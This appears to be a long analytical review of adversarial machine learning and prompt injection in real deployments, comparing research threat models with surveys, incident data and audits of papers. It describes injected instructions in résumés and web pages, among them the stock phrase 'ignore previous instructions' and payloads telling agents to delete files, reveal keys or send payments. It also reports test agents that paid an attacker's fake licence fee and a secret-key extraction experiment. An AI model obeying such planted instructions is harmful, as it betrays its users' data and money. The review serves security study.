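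If a better version needs only 90 queries, all of that 4.8% is exposed, and so are any systems in the "fewer than 100" row that allow at least 90. This brings the total to between 28.9% and 44.4%. The improvement could matter a great deal or hardly at all, because nobody knows where the limits fall within each row. A system that allows 50 queries is protected against both versions. Cutting an attack from 50,000 queries to 5,000 would look impressive in a paper, but it would add at most 7.4 percentage points, since both numbers fall in the same row.

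The 36.5% in the row for no queries presumably chose "<10", the lowest answer to the printed question, which has no option for zero. Some of their systems may therefore accept a few inputs, which would be enough for an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on another model and submits it once. Elsewhere in the study, 48.1% say that outsiders cannot query the model.

Few systems sit in the middle, probably because companies decide whether to open a model to outsiders but rarely decide how many queries an outsider may make in total. A model that forecasts demand for the purchasing department has no public interface, while a translation service is meant for public use. Such a service may limit the rate of queries, but the question covered the model's whole lifetime, and a limit of 60 a minute still allows 86,400 a day. Researchers compete to lower the number of queries, and Grosse and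 colleagues suggest that this may be why research is concentrated in the middle, between 100 and 1,000 queries.

Image benchmarks may also overstate how much query limits constrain real attackers. More than half of respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features. On a fraud model with 50 features, the crude method above needs only 50 queries per estimate, provided that the attacker can see a score and change every feature. Attackers often can't change features such as account history. The researchers found no significant relationship between the size of a system's inputs and the number of queries it allowed, so systems with smaller inputs do not seem to have tighter query limits.

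### The attackers in the papers do exist

For each of the six attacks, some respondents reported systems that met the conditions. This contradicts the strongest version of the complaint about threat models, that researchers study attackers whom nobody faces. Even the 4.1% for white-box evasion represents about 11 systems in the sample. The survey also counts each classifier once, whether it is used by 20 colleagues or screens uploads from millions of people, so a rare kind of access could still affect many users.

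The complaint is still partly right, because papers often assume the attacker has more training data or more queries than most respondents would allow. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks that alter less than 10% of the training data or use fewer than 100 queries. They also describe attackers whom researchers have largely overlooked because these attackers have less access than usual. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, and in roughly 10% they could see outputs but not choose the inputs.

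Access also doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, so a survey of access would count a system as exposed even if attacks on it rarely work. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports a test of BASES, a black-box attack, on two versions of the same image classifier. The attack succeeded 81.08% of the time on the ordinary version. On a version hardened by adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, it succeeded 2.56% of the time, even with four times the budget.

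### The case for assuming the worst

That result also helps explain why researchers defend generous assumptions about attackers' access. Adversarial training usually prepares a model for an attacker who can compute its gradients, and in this test it also stopped an attacker who could not.

The general argument is simple. An attacker with the model's parameters can do everything that a black-box attacker can, because he or she can run a private copy and query it without limit. Write s(K) for the success rate of the best possible attack with access K. Then

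s(100 queries) ≤ s(unlimited queries) ≤ s(parameters)

as long as the attacker's goal and the permitted changes to the input stay the same. If the best white-box attack succeeds on 20% of images, no attacker with less access can do better. One test then covers many attackers, including some whom the defender has not thought of.

The inequality applies to the best possible attack, but a paper reports only the best attack the researchers managed to run. If a stronger one exists, 20% is too low and the guarantee fails. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who can make larger changes, as in the MNIST experiment by Gilmer and colleagues.

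Researchers also have reason not to rely on limited access, because secrecy protects a model less than it seems to. An attacker can build a surrogate model and compute an adversarial example that fools it, and the same example will often fool the target. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, because designs leak and are hard to replace afterward.

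The second is that access changes. An employee can copy a model's parameters, and a company can open an internal tool to its customers. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams that released AI agents to their own staff first because mistakes there do less harm. A team that had tested its agent only against the access outsiders had on the first day would have to test it again when it opened the agent to customers. Grosse and colleagues, the main critics here of assuming that attackers have generous access, accept a form of this point. They note that companies that now allow unlimited queries could easily limit them, and they advise against basing a security assessment on settings that can change.

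### What a bound leaves out

Worst-case scores are not enough for a security team to decide which of its weak systems to fix first. For example, a company might have two image classifiers, each of which a white-box attacker can fool on 95% of images. One inspects parts on the company's own production line, and the other screens pictures uploaded by the public. The team should almost certainly fix the upload filter first, because any attacker can submit images to it.

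*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a way to rank risks that includes this information:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

E is exposure, F is the attack's feasibility (the knowledge, access and money it takes, and whether it can be repeated), I is impact, D is the maturity of the defences and O is observability. The score applies to a deployment, including its data, tools, permissions and human oversight, so two products built on the same model can rank very differently. A white-box success rate helps to estimate perhaps one of the five terms. A team still has to decide how much each term counts, with little guidance. According to *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), the literature offers few methods that assess a whole language-model system and help its owners choose between defences.

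Assuming the worst about attackers' access can also do harm. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images, a production line that uses it will make more inspection errors to guard against an attacker who cannot reach the camera.

The worst case is the better guide when a company chooses a design it cannot easily replace or releases a model whose users it cannot predict, but attackers' actual access is more useful for deciding what to repair this month. Papers could serve both purposes if they reported success at several levels of access, such as 10, 100 and 10,000 queries as well as full knowledge of the model. A team could then look up the level closest to its own system, whereas with a single white-box figure it has to guess how quickly the danger falls as access shrinks. Knowing what attackers are willing to spend would narrow the list of repairs further.

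### Chatbots, open models and agents

The 2023 answers mostly describe conventional machine learning. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they warned that patterns of access would change. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group the same questions since, but later studies provide some of the same information.

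A public chatbot belongs in the table's "unlimited" row. Anyone can submit text and read the reply, and a user who reaches a limit can often wait or open another account. An attack that needs several thousand queries is therefore more plausible against a chatbot than against the typical system in the survey. The parameters of the leading commercial models are secret, so white-box attacks on them still require a leak or an insider.

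But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. If a company runs one unchanged, every attacker who knows which model it is has white-box access, even if the company would say otherwise in a survey. If the company has fine-tuned the model, the attacker can still download the original, which should be an unusually good surrogate for the target.

Some companies also leave these models open to queries. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Its interface lets users query, create and delete models, and has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the usual container setup can open it to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet's standard (IPv4) addresses for such servers almost every day for a year. It found 10,473 on the first day, in February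 2025, and 16,059 on the last, in February 2026. The servers also listed their models, so a stranger could learn which parameters to download.

The scan measured access, which gives it a clear advantage over a questionnaire. Someone who has exposed a server by accident would truthfully report that outsiders cannot reach it, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents could describe only the channels they knew about. But Xu and colleagues counted addresses, and an address may belong to a hobbyist or a short experiment. Over the year they saw 152,137 addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day and 10.3% on at least 90 days. The scan also could not count the Ollama servers that are properly closed, so it gives no percentage to compare with the 4.1%.

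For agents, the 2023 questions miss the most important kind of access. Respondents said whether outsiders could submit inputs to a model, and the researchers treated such inputs as queries. An attacker like the sender of the EchoLeak email is not a user and only has to write something that the agent will read. The owner of an email assistant used only by employees could honestly answer that third parties have no access, even though anyone with an email address can send text that the assistant will read.

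Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 agents in production or pilot use. Among the 67 agents whose main users were reported, 52.2% mainly served employees and 40.3% mainly served external customers. Agents built for employees may still read text written by outsiders, though they would look fairly safe by the reasoning of the 2023 survey. Of about 29 agents whose data sources were reported, roughly 10 retrieved public data and 26 took in information from databases. Databases can also contain outsiders' text, such as support tickets or job applications, so the number of agents that read untrusted text is probably higher than 10, though there are too few answers to estimate the share precisely.

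The same study suggests that fine-tuning is less common among agents than it was among the 2023 respondents. Of 20 agents examined through interviews, 14 used models without further training, and 17 used closed models. Attackers cannot plant a backdoor through a customer's own training data when there is none, but a backdoor in the supplier's model would reach every customer.

Product documents show that an outsider may need to do little to reach an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents from public information, without testing them. Five work mainly by operating a browser or a device, and researchers had documented prompt-injection flaws in two of those. Six of the business agents can start work when an event such as a new email occurs, with no person involved while they carry out the task. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context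 Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and each connection may bring in text from someone the owner has never dealt with. The index covers well-known products and does not record how customers configure them, so it does not show how many of these routes are open in a given company. Where an agent does act on incoming email, an attacker can reach it with a single message and needs no query budget.

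## What attackers do to systems in use

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of which methods attackers choose once they can reach a model. They studied a commercial phishing detector, Facebook's defences against spam and a contest for evading phishing detectors. Four of the six researchers worked at Norton, Meta or the security firm Robust Intelligence, and the case studies draw on data and designs that outsiders rarely see.

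### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The detector belongs to a security company that the paper doesn't name. Several image classifiers analyze a screenshot of each web page. One identifies logos, for example, and another detects login forms. Together they score how likely the page is to be phishing. The system decides clear cases automatically and sends the rest to human analysts.

In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites received inconclusive scores. Two researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 or so, about 98% of those reviewed, looked unlike anything in the training data because of ordinary changes on the web. For instance, some companies had new logos, and Netflix kept changing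 its background.

The 100 candidates used these tricks:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking keep text-recognition software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used them for decades. None of the tricks requires a gradient. A phisher would also have struggled to get feedback from this detector, because that meant buying the vendor's product, opening the phishing page and waiting for it to appear on a blocklist.

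This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence that optimised attacks are absent. An optimised attack aims for a clearly harmless score, and the system let pages with such scores through without any analyst seeing them. The researchers were therefore searching among attacks that had only partly succeeded. They also searched by eye, which is an unreliable way to find very small changes. They acknowledge that they could not tell for certain whether an attacker had made a given page using gradients or an educated guess, and that only the attacker would know.

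### Facebook's four layers

Facebook's system for stopping spam has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Papers on evading spam filters usually assume a single classifier that examines a post and returns a decision the spammer can see.

| Layer | What it checks | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting | Bulk scraping, and attacks that send many queries in a short time |
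| Access | Whether the account obtained its permissions legitimately | Fake and hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | How fast the account acts, what it does and whom it contacts | Spam campaigns, fake engagement |
| Application | The content itself | Nudity, hate speech, gun sales |

The deep-learning classifiers that researchers often attack are used mostly in the last layer. The first three layers are mostly standard security practice, and parts of them may not use machine learning.

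Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four layers independently stops 80% of a spammer's attempts. Then 0.2⁴ of the attempts, or 16 in 10,000, get through. If the spammer finds an adversarial example that always fools the content classifier, which is one of the layers, this rises to 0.2³, or 80 in 10,000. A paper could correctly report a 100% success rate against the classifier while more than 99% of attempts on the whole system still failed.

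In practice the layers affect one another. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook may allow it fewer actions. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may respond with a ban, a CAPTCHA (a test to show that the user is human), or nothing for the time being, and it may treat two identical posts differently. A black-box attack therefore lacks the consistent feedback it depends on.

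The case study describes a design but gives no catch rates, so it doesn't show how well the layers work or what spammers tried. It supports the complaint about how papers evaluate attacks more than the one about which attackers they assume. However, someone who posts a prohibited image by hand from a genuine account has no reason to fail the first three checks, which leaves the content classifier as nearly the whole defence. Research on evading the classifier applies quite directly to that case.

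### 320 queries and 42 days

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organisers' account, describes a contest at MLSEC 2021, a machine-learning security competition. Nine participants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to alter each page until seven models each put its probability of phishing below 10%, without changing how it looked in a browser. A page earned one point for each model it evaded, for a maximum total of 70, and the number of queries broke ties. Each successive model was harder to fool because the organisers had restricted more of its input features to a fixed range.

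| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

The team in last place sent more queries than all the others combined. The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build a surrogate model, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Instead, like the third-placed contestant, they used their knowledge of web pages to disguise the page's code so that the detectors processed mostly harmless material while a browser still displayed the original page. CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about how the detection worked, had needed about 5,000 queries.

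Papers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries. The winning attack used 47% fewer queries than the one in third place. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winners, two Kaspersky scientists, made their last submission on day 42. That is 84 person-days against 12, a sevenfold difference, although Apruzzese and colleagues call it eightfold. If a query cost one cent, the winners would have saved $2.88 but worked up to 72 more person-days.

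Those days measure elapsed time, not hours of work. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, and the contest rewarded them for using fewer queries, which had no other benefit. So the difference in effort is unknown, but it could easily outweigh the difference in queries. The fourth team's attack seems to have been largely automated and may have taken the least human effort of the four. A criminal who pays for labour might well prefer it if the target allows 10,000 queries and returns an exact probability each time, as the contest's detectors did. Facebook's automation layer exists partly to prevent this kind of attack.

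### When the cheap trick wins

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that threat models should include costs, among them the attacker's time and expertise. They start from the premise that a real attacker chooses the cheapest strategy that achieves the goal. More generally, the attacker compares the expected profit of each option,

V = p × G − C

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and C the cost of the attempt, and picks the option with the highest V. If every V is negative, the attacker does nothing.

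In this example with invented numbers, a phishing page that gets past the filter earns the attacker $1,000. Blurring the logo costs $50 a page and works 20% of the time, so the expected profit per page is 0.2 × 1,000 − 50 = $150. An optimised attack costs $20 a page and works 60% of the time, but the attacker must first spend $20,000 to build the tool. Over N pages, its expected profit per page is 580 − 20,000/N dollars.

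| Situation | Blurred logo, profit per page | Optimised attack, profit per page |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages | $150 | −$420 |
| 200 pages | $150 | $480 |
| Defender learns to recognise the tool's pages after 30 | $150 | −$87 |
| 200 pages, but a better filter cuts the blurred logo's success to 5% | $0 | $480 |
| One page, aimed at a target worth $1 million | $199,950 | $579,980 |

In the basic case, the optimised attack is the better choice from the 47th page onward, so it suits an attacker who operates at scale. The third row shows why few attackers may reach that scale. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the main expense is building a tool whose attacks are varied enough that defenders can't recognise them by a shared feature, rather than computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many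 attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

The last two rows are less comforting. Attackers have little reason to optimise as long as simple tricks work, so the absence of attackers who optimise is partly a result of weak defences elsewhere. A company that blocks the simple tricks, or holds something worth a million dollars, should expect more capable attackers than those in the average record. Blocking simple tricks is still worthwhile because, although some attackers will switch to better tools, the others will give up. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

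### Incidents that nobody records

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their 2023 talk, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

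Eight results would be 0.5% of the database, but a keyword search can miss relevant reports. A journalist who wrote that spammers had got around a filter would have described evasion without using either term. An attack also enters such a database only after somebody has noticed it, traced it to the model and published an account. If victims noticed half of all attacks, correctly traced a fifth of those and made a tenth of those public (invented numbers again), the database would contain one attack in 100. The attack rates that practitioners report in surveys also leave out attacks that they didn't notice or didn't trace to the model.

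Successful attacks are the least likely to be recorded. A phishing page that a detector scores as low-risk reaches its victims, who may never learn that it was checked. If a fraud model approves a fraudulent transaction, the company may add it to its training data as an example of normal behaviour. Failed attempts trigger alarms and leave logs, so incident records probably exaggerate how crude attackers are, though nobody can say by how much.

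This is why the authors wrote that they could not yet prove the claim in their title. They suggested forensic methods that could determine how an attacker produced an input. More than three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeats that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It cites Apruzzese for this and reports no new search, so it adds little to the earlier evidence.

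### Hidden text in résumés

Language models made one kind of attack much easier, because anyone who can write a sentence can attempt prompt injection. The best measurement of how many people try it comes from hiring. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés that the recruitment-software company hireEZ had collected between July 2019 and December 2025. This appears to be the study Loukides cited when he argued that security professionals worry too little about prompt injection.

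The researchers' detector first looks for text that a person could not see, such as tiny letters or white letters on a white page. A language model then classifies any hidden text as attempted manipulation or an accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Manual checks suggested that 86% of these detections were correct, which would lower the share to 0.9%. The researchers also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared, so they call 1% a conservative lower bound. But with a sample that small, up to about 3% of cleared résumés could still contain hidden text, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

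Most of this text was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because it contained no instructions. In the more recent of the study's two datasets, 90.5% of the flagged résumés hid only professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The share was 95.7% in the other dataset, which goes back to 2019. Applicants were already hiding such keywords then, before screening with language models was common, presumably to fool keyword-matching software. By these percentages, about 140 résumés contained explicit instructions to a model. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 applicants would face about seven such attempts, not the 100 that the headline figure implies.

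The trend is also less alarming than the paper's abstract suggests when it reports a noticeable increase in prevalence over the past one to two years. In the longer dataset, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset, the number of such résumés kept growing, but only because applications grew faster than the share fell.

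About 60% of the instructions combined several plain-language tricks, such as telling the model to disregard its task and then praising the applicant. About 28% were simple demands like "Hire Me". Zhang and colleagues found no text optimised against a model; such text usually reads as gibberish. The detector may have missed some, since its language model could mistake gibberish for a file-conversion error. But job applicants normally cannot query an employer's screening system, and few would know which model to optimise against.

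The study did not measure whether the hidden text worked. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly answers that question with controlled experiments that added subtle self-promotion but no new qualifications. This reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used the trick. When the candidates differed in quality, it helped less on average, although a weaker candidate occasionally overtook a stronger one. The trick therefore works best when it is rare, as Zhang and colleagues found it to be. It also leaves no obvious victim, because applicants who drop in the ranking never find out.

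### Instructions on the open web

Most of the hidden instructions that researchers have counted on public websites come from the sites' own operators. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and checked the matches partly by hand. They found 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, and users had placed 1.8% through comments and other contributions. The rest appeared in material that others had published on a platform, such as job postings.

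Many website operators wanted to protect their content from AI crawlers or to identify automated visitors. The most widespread template is an instruction for a model to return random numbers. Other templates promote a product or website, which is closer to an attack on the reader. Khodayari and colleagues tested the effect in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when given a page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

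In the full dataset, which includes results from two other search services, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The attackers' apparent lack of originality is partly a product of the method, because the researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases and their variants, such as "ignore previous instructions". The count would miss injections that used fresh wording or an optimised string of characters. A web archive also excludes email, which EchoLeak used.

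Google repeatedly scanned the same archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

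### Criminals, researchers and everyone else

Forcepoint also published ten injections from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that some were fairly harmless, such as one that told models to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. Others told agents to delete files, reveal secret keys or send a payment of $5,000. A Forcepoint researcher inferred from the detail of the payment instructions that the attacker meant them for immediate use. That inference is plausible, but it doesn't show that any agent paid.

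Two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented by July 2026 offer better evidence about the results of attacks. In one, a fake page for a software library told AI coding agents to buy a licence for about $3 in cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the attacker's wallet and found some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. When Zscaler tried the page on its own test agent with 26 different models, four made the payment.

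The second campaign imitated a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings and told agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that two models rated the fake as legitimate when they had no trusted reference, but none did once Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

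Researchers are behind many of the more elaborate attacks. EchoLeak, a demonstration by researchers, received an official vulnerability number, CVE-2025-32711, which identifies a flaw but does not mean that a criminal has exploited it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory. Such demonstrations show that an attack on a real product is possible, but not how often anyone else attempts it, so counting them as incidents would make attacks on agents look more common than the evidence supports.

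Counts of attacks on machine-learning systems can also go wrong by including attacks in which AI was the attacker's tool and not the target. In November 2026, India's computer emergency response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). These attacks are serious and cause real losses, but the use of AI alone does not make them attacks on machine-learning systems.

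Much of the recorded prompt injection comes from people and companies that a security team might not think of as attackers. Job applicants and website operators are the largest groups. In 2025, some academic authors hid instructions in their own papers to influence peer review, as Zhang and colleagues note. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud would stop using an anti-abuse measure that sent agents prompts seeking local data and operating instructions. None of these parties needed to break into a system, and each had an ordinary reason to care what a model did with its text.

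Attackers now use some methods that papers describe. Most types of instruction in the résumés had appeared in earlier research, but the same ideas also circulate on forums and career-advice sites, so the applicants may not have read any papers. The evidence for optimised attacks is still as weak as it was for phishing pages in 2022. Zhang and colleagues found none, and the search for known phrases on the web was very unlikely to find any.

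Economics probably explains part of this. Publishing an injection costs almost nothing, so it can be profitable even if only one agent in 100 obeys it, and an attacker gains little by spending money on a better one. That could change if models stop following plainly worded instructions while agents gain control over larger payments. Attackers would then have a reason to optimise their injections, and they could do so against open-weight models.

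## What audits of the published papers find

The few records of real attacks mostly show simple tricks. To see whether papers study the same kinds of attack, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security) published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on attacking or defending machine-learning models and recorded how each study was done.

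| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Considers only deep learning | 89% (78 papers) |
| Tests on images | 63% |
| Studies evasion | 52% |
| Releases its code | 51% |
| Never mentions cost | 27% |
| Experiments on a real system | 20% |
| Tests on malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |
| Gives a cost in money | 3% (3 papers) |

About 55 papers tested on images and only about four on malware, phishing or intrusion, where attackers have an obvious financial motive. Most papers mention cost in some form, but attack papers usually count queries and defence papers measure lost performance. The three papers that gave a sum of money included only expenses. None measured people's time, although time was the largest difference between first and third place in the phishing contest.

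About 18 papers did experiment on real systems. Some also attacked parts of a system outside the model. Xiao and colleagues used images whose content changes when the software prepares them for the model, so the attack succeeds even though the model correctly labels what it receives. Nassi and colleagues got real cars to stop for a "phantom", a human figure with no depth, by exploiting a policy of prioritizing anything shaped like a person.

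Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each of the 88 papers is individually correct, and that testing a neural network on images is a legitimate experiment. They object that the papers together leave blind spots that no single author created.

They also found that researchers use basic terms inconsistently. For Co and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data to train a substitute on. Suya and colleagues give their black-box attacker ready-made models for the same task. The second attacker is much stronger, so comparing the two papers' black-box success rates will mislead a reader about which attack is better. Hui and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows everything except the training data, which Shan and colleagues call "white-box". Apruzzese and colleagues would replace these labels with a statement of whether the attacker's knowledge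 of each component is perfect, limited or zero.

The count covers only 88 papers from these four conferences, in a field with thousands. Security reviewers presumably care more than most reviewers about realistic attackers, so the rest of the literature may well be less practical.

### Detectors that work better on paper

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020; USENIX Security 2022) audited papers that use machine learning for security work, such as detecting malware or intrusions. These papers mostly do not study attacks on models, but the audit is still relevant because a security team might buy or build these detectors, and an attacker would then try to evade them.

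The researchers skimmed ten years of papers from the same four conferences and picked 30 as representative. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and a third helped settle disputes. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, some of them only in part. The most common was sampling bias, which affected 90% of the papers and means that the data does not represent the problem the detector is supposed to solve. The researchers chose the papers by hand, so the 90% is not an estimate for the whole field.

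Arp and colleagues demonstrated sampling bias with Android malware. Researchers often take apps from a large public archive, in which harmless apps come mostly from Google's store and malicious ones mostly from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN, a well-known detector, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets. When they repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store, the share of malware that DREBIN caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. DREBIN had partly learned to recognise where an app came from, since one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store.

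Accuracy barely reflected the problem, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%. With ten harmless apps for every malicious one, a detector can miss much of the malware and still classify most apps correctly.

Rare attacks also cause the base-rate fallacy, which is the mistake of judging a detector without asking how common attacks are. If a fraction π of events are attacks, and the detector catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of harmless events, then the share of alarms that are real is

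πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events can still produce mostly false alarms. Arp and colleagues point out that with 100 harmless events for each attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. If only one event in 10,000 is an attack, an analyst has to dismiss roughly a hundred false alarms for each attack found. Three of the 30 papers overlooked this problem. The mistake is less common than sampling bias, but a team that buys such a detector would notice the false alarms on the first day.

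In a third experiment, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from neural networks, with a simple baseline that its designers had not tested. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet of network traffic. The baseline only counts packets in ten-second windows and raises an alarm when the count is unusual. On a recording of an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over household devices, the baseline caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack was conspicuous enough for even this rule to detect, so the result doesn't show that packet counting is a good defence. Testing a simple baseline would have shown Kitsune's designers that their data was too easy.

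More than half of the 30 papers also had, at least in part, an inappropriate threat model, meaning they built a detector without properly considering that somebody might attack it. Arp and colleagues recommend testing with white-box attacks where possible. The complaint that researchers assume attackers who are too powerful concerns different papers. Specialists in adversarial machine learning often assume an attacker who knows everything, while people who build detectors often forget the attacker altogether.

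Arp and colleagues contacted 135 researchers whose papers they had audited, and 49 responded, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and 92% agreed that security papers often test only in the laboratory. On particular pitfalls, they agreed with the reviewers' findings 63% of the time on average. The respondents therefore supported the general diagnosis, but many of the individual findings remain open to argument.

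### Papers on language models and security

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit for language models. The team ran a keyword search of four security and four software-engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024. From more than 1,000 candidates, they kept all 72 papers in which a language model was essential to a security task or was itself the object of study. Fifteen reviewers looked for nine pitfalls, with two reviewers per paper. Their initial agreement was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

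Each of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. Only 38 of the papers concern the security or safety of the models themselves. The other 34 use models as tools, for instance to find or repair vulnerable code. On average, about 20% of the nine pitfalls were fully present in a paper on model security, compared with 28% in a paper on repairing vulnerabilities, the worst category in the second group.

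The headline figure also depends heavily on the most common pitfall, model ambiguity, in which a paper doesn't identify its model precisely enough for others to find it. This affected 62 papers at least in part. None of them discussed it, which is unsurprising because an author who noticed the gap would have filled it in. Excluding model ambiguity raises the share of pitfalls discussed to about a fifth.

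Still, a missing version number can matter a lot. Evertz and colleagues gave several models a secret key and told them to protect it, then attacked each version about 1,000 times, using 16 types of attack. Some of the open-weight models had been quantised, which means each parameter was stored with fewer bits to save memory.

| Model | Version | Attempts that extracted the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 4.6% |
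| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | Three versions from 2024 | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unquantised | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Unquantised | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2-bit | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Unquantised | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2-bit | 1.6% |

Two teams could both attack "GPT-3.5 Turbo" and report results that differ by a factor of more than three without either making a mistake. There is also no simple correction for quantisation, because the 2-bit version of CodeLlama was far easier to attack than the original, while the 2-bit Llama 2 was harder.

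The same experiment illustrates the surrogate fallacy, in which researchers test one model and draw conclusions about others. The reviewers found it in 34 papers, though in 19 of these it affected only part of the work. Researchers understandably test small open-weight models because they are cheap and don't change unexpectedly. But someone who tested only Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that language models leak secrets about one time in five would have overstated the rate for GPT-4o at least twentyfold. All of these models are old by now, so the figures are little guide to current products, but they show how much a result can depend on the model tested.

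Data leakage, where a model has already seen the material used to test it, is harder to establish. Evertz and colleagues measured its effect by deliberately adding part of the test set to the training data of a model that detects vulnerable code. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of alarms that are correct.) More leakage raised the score further, almost linearly.

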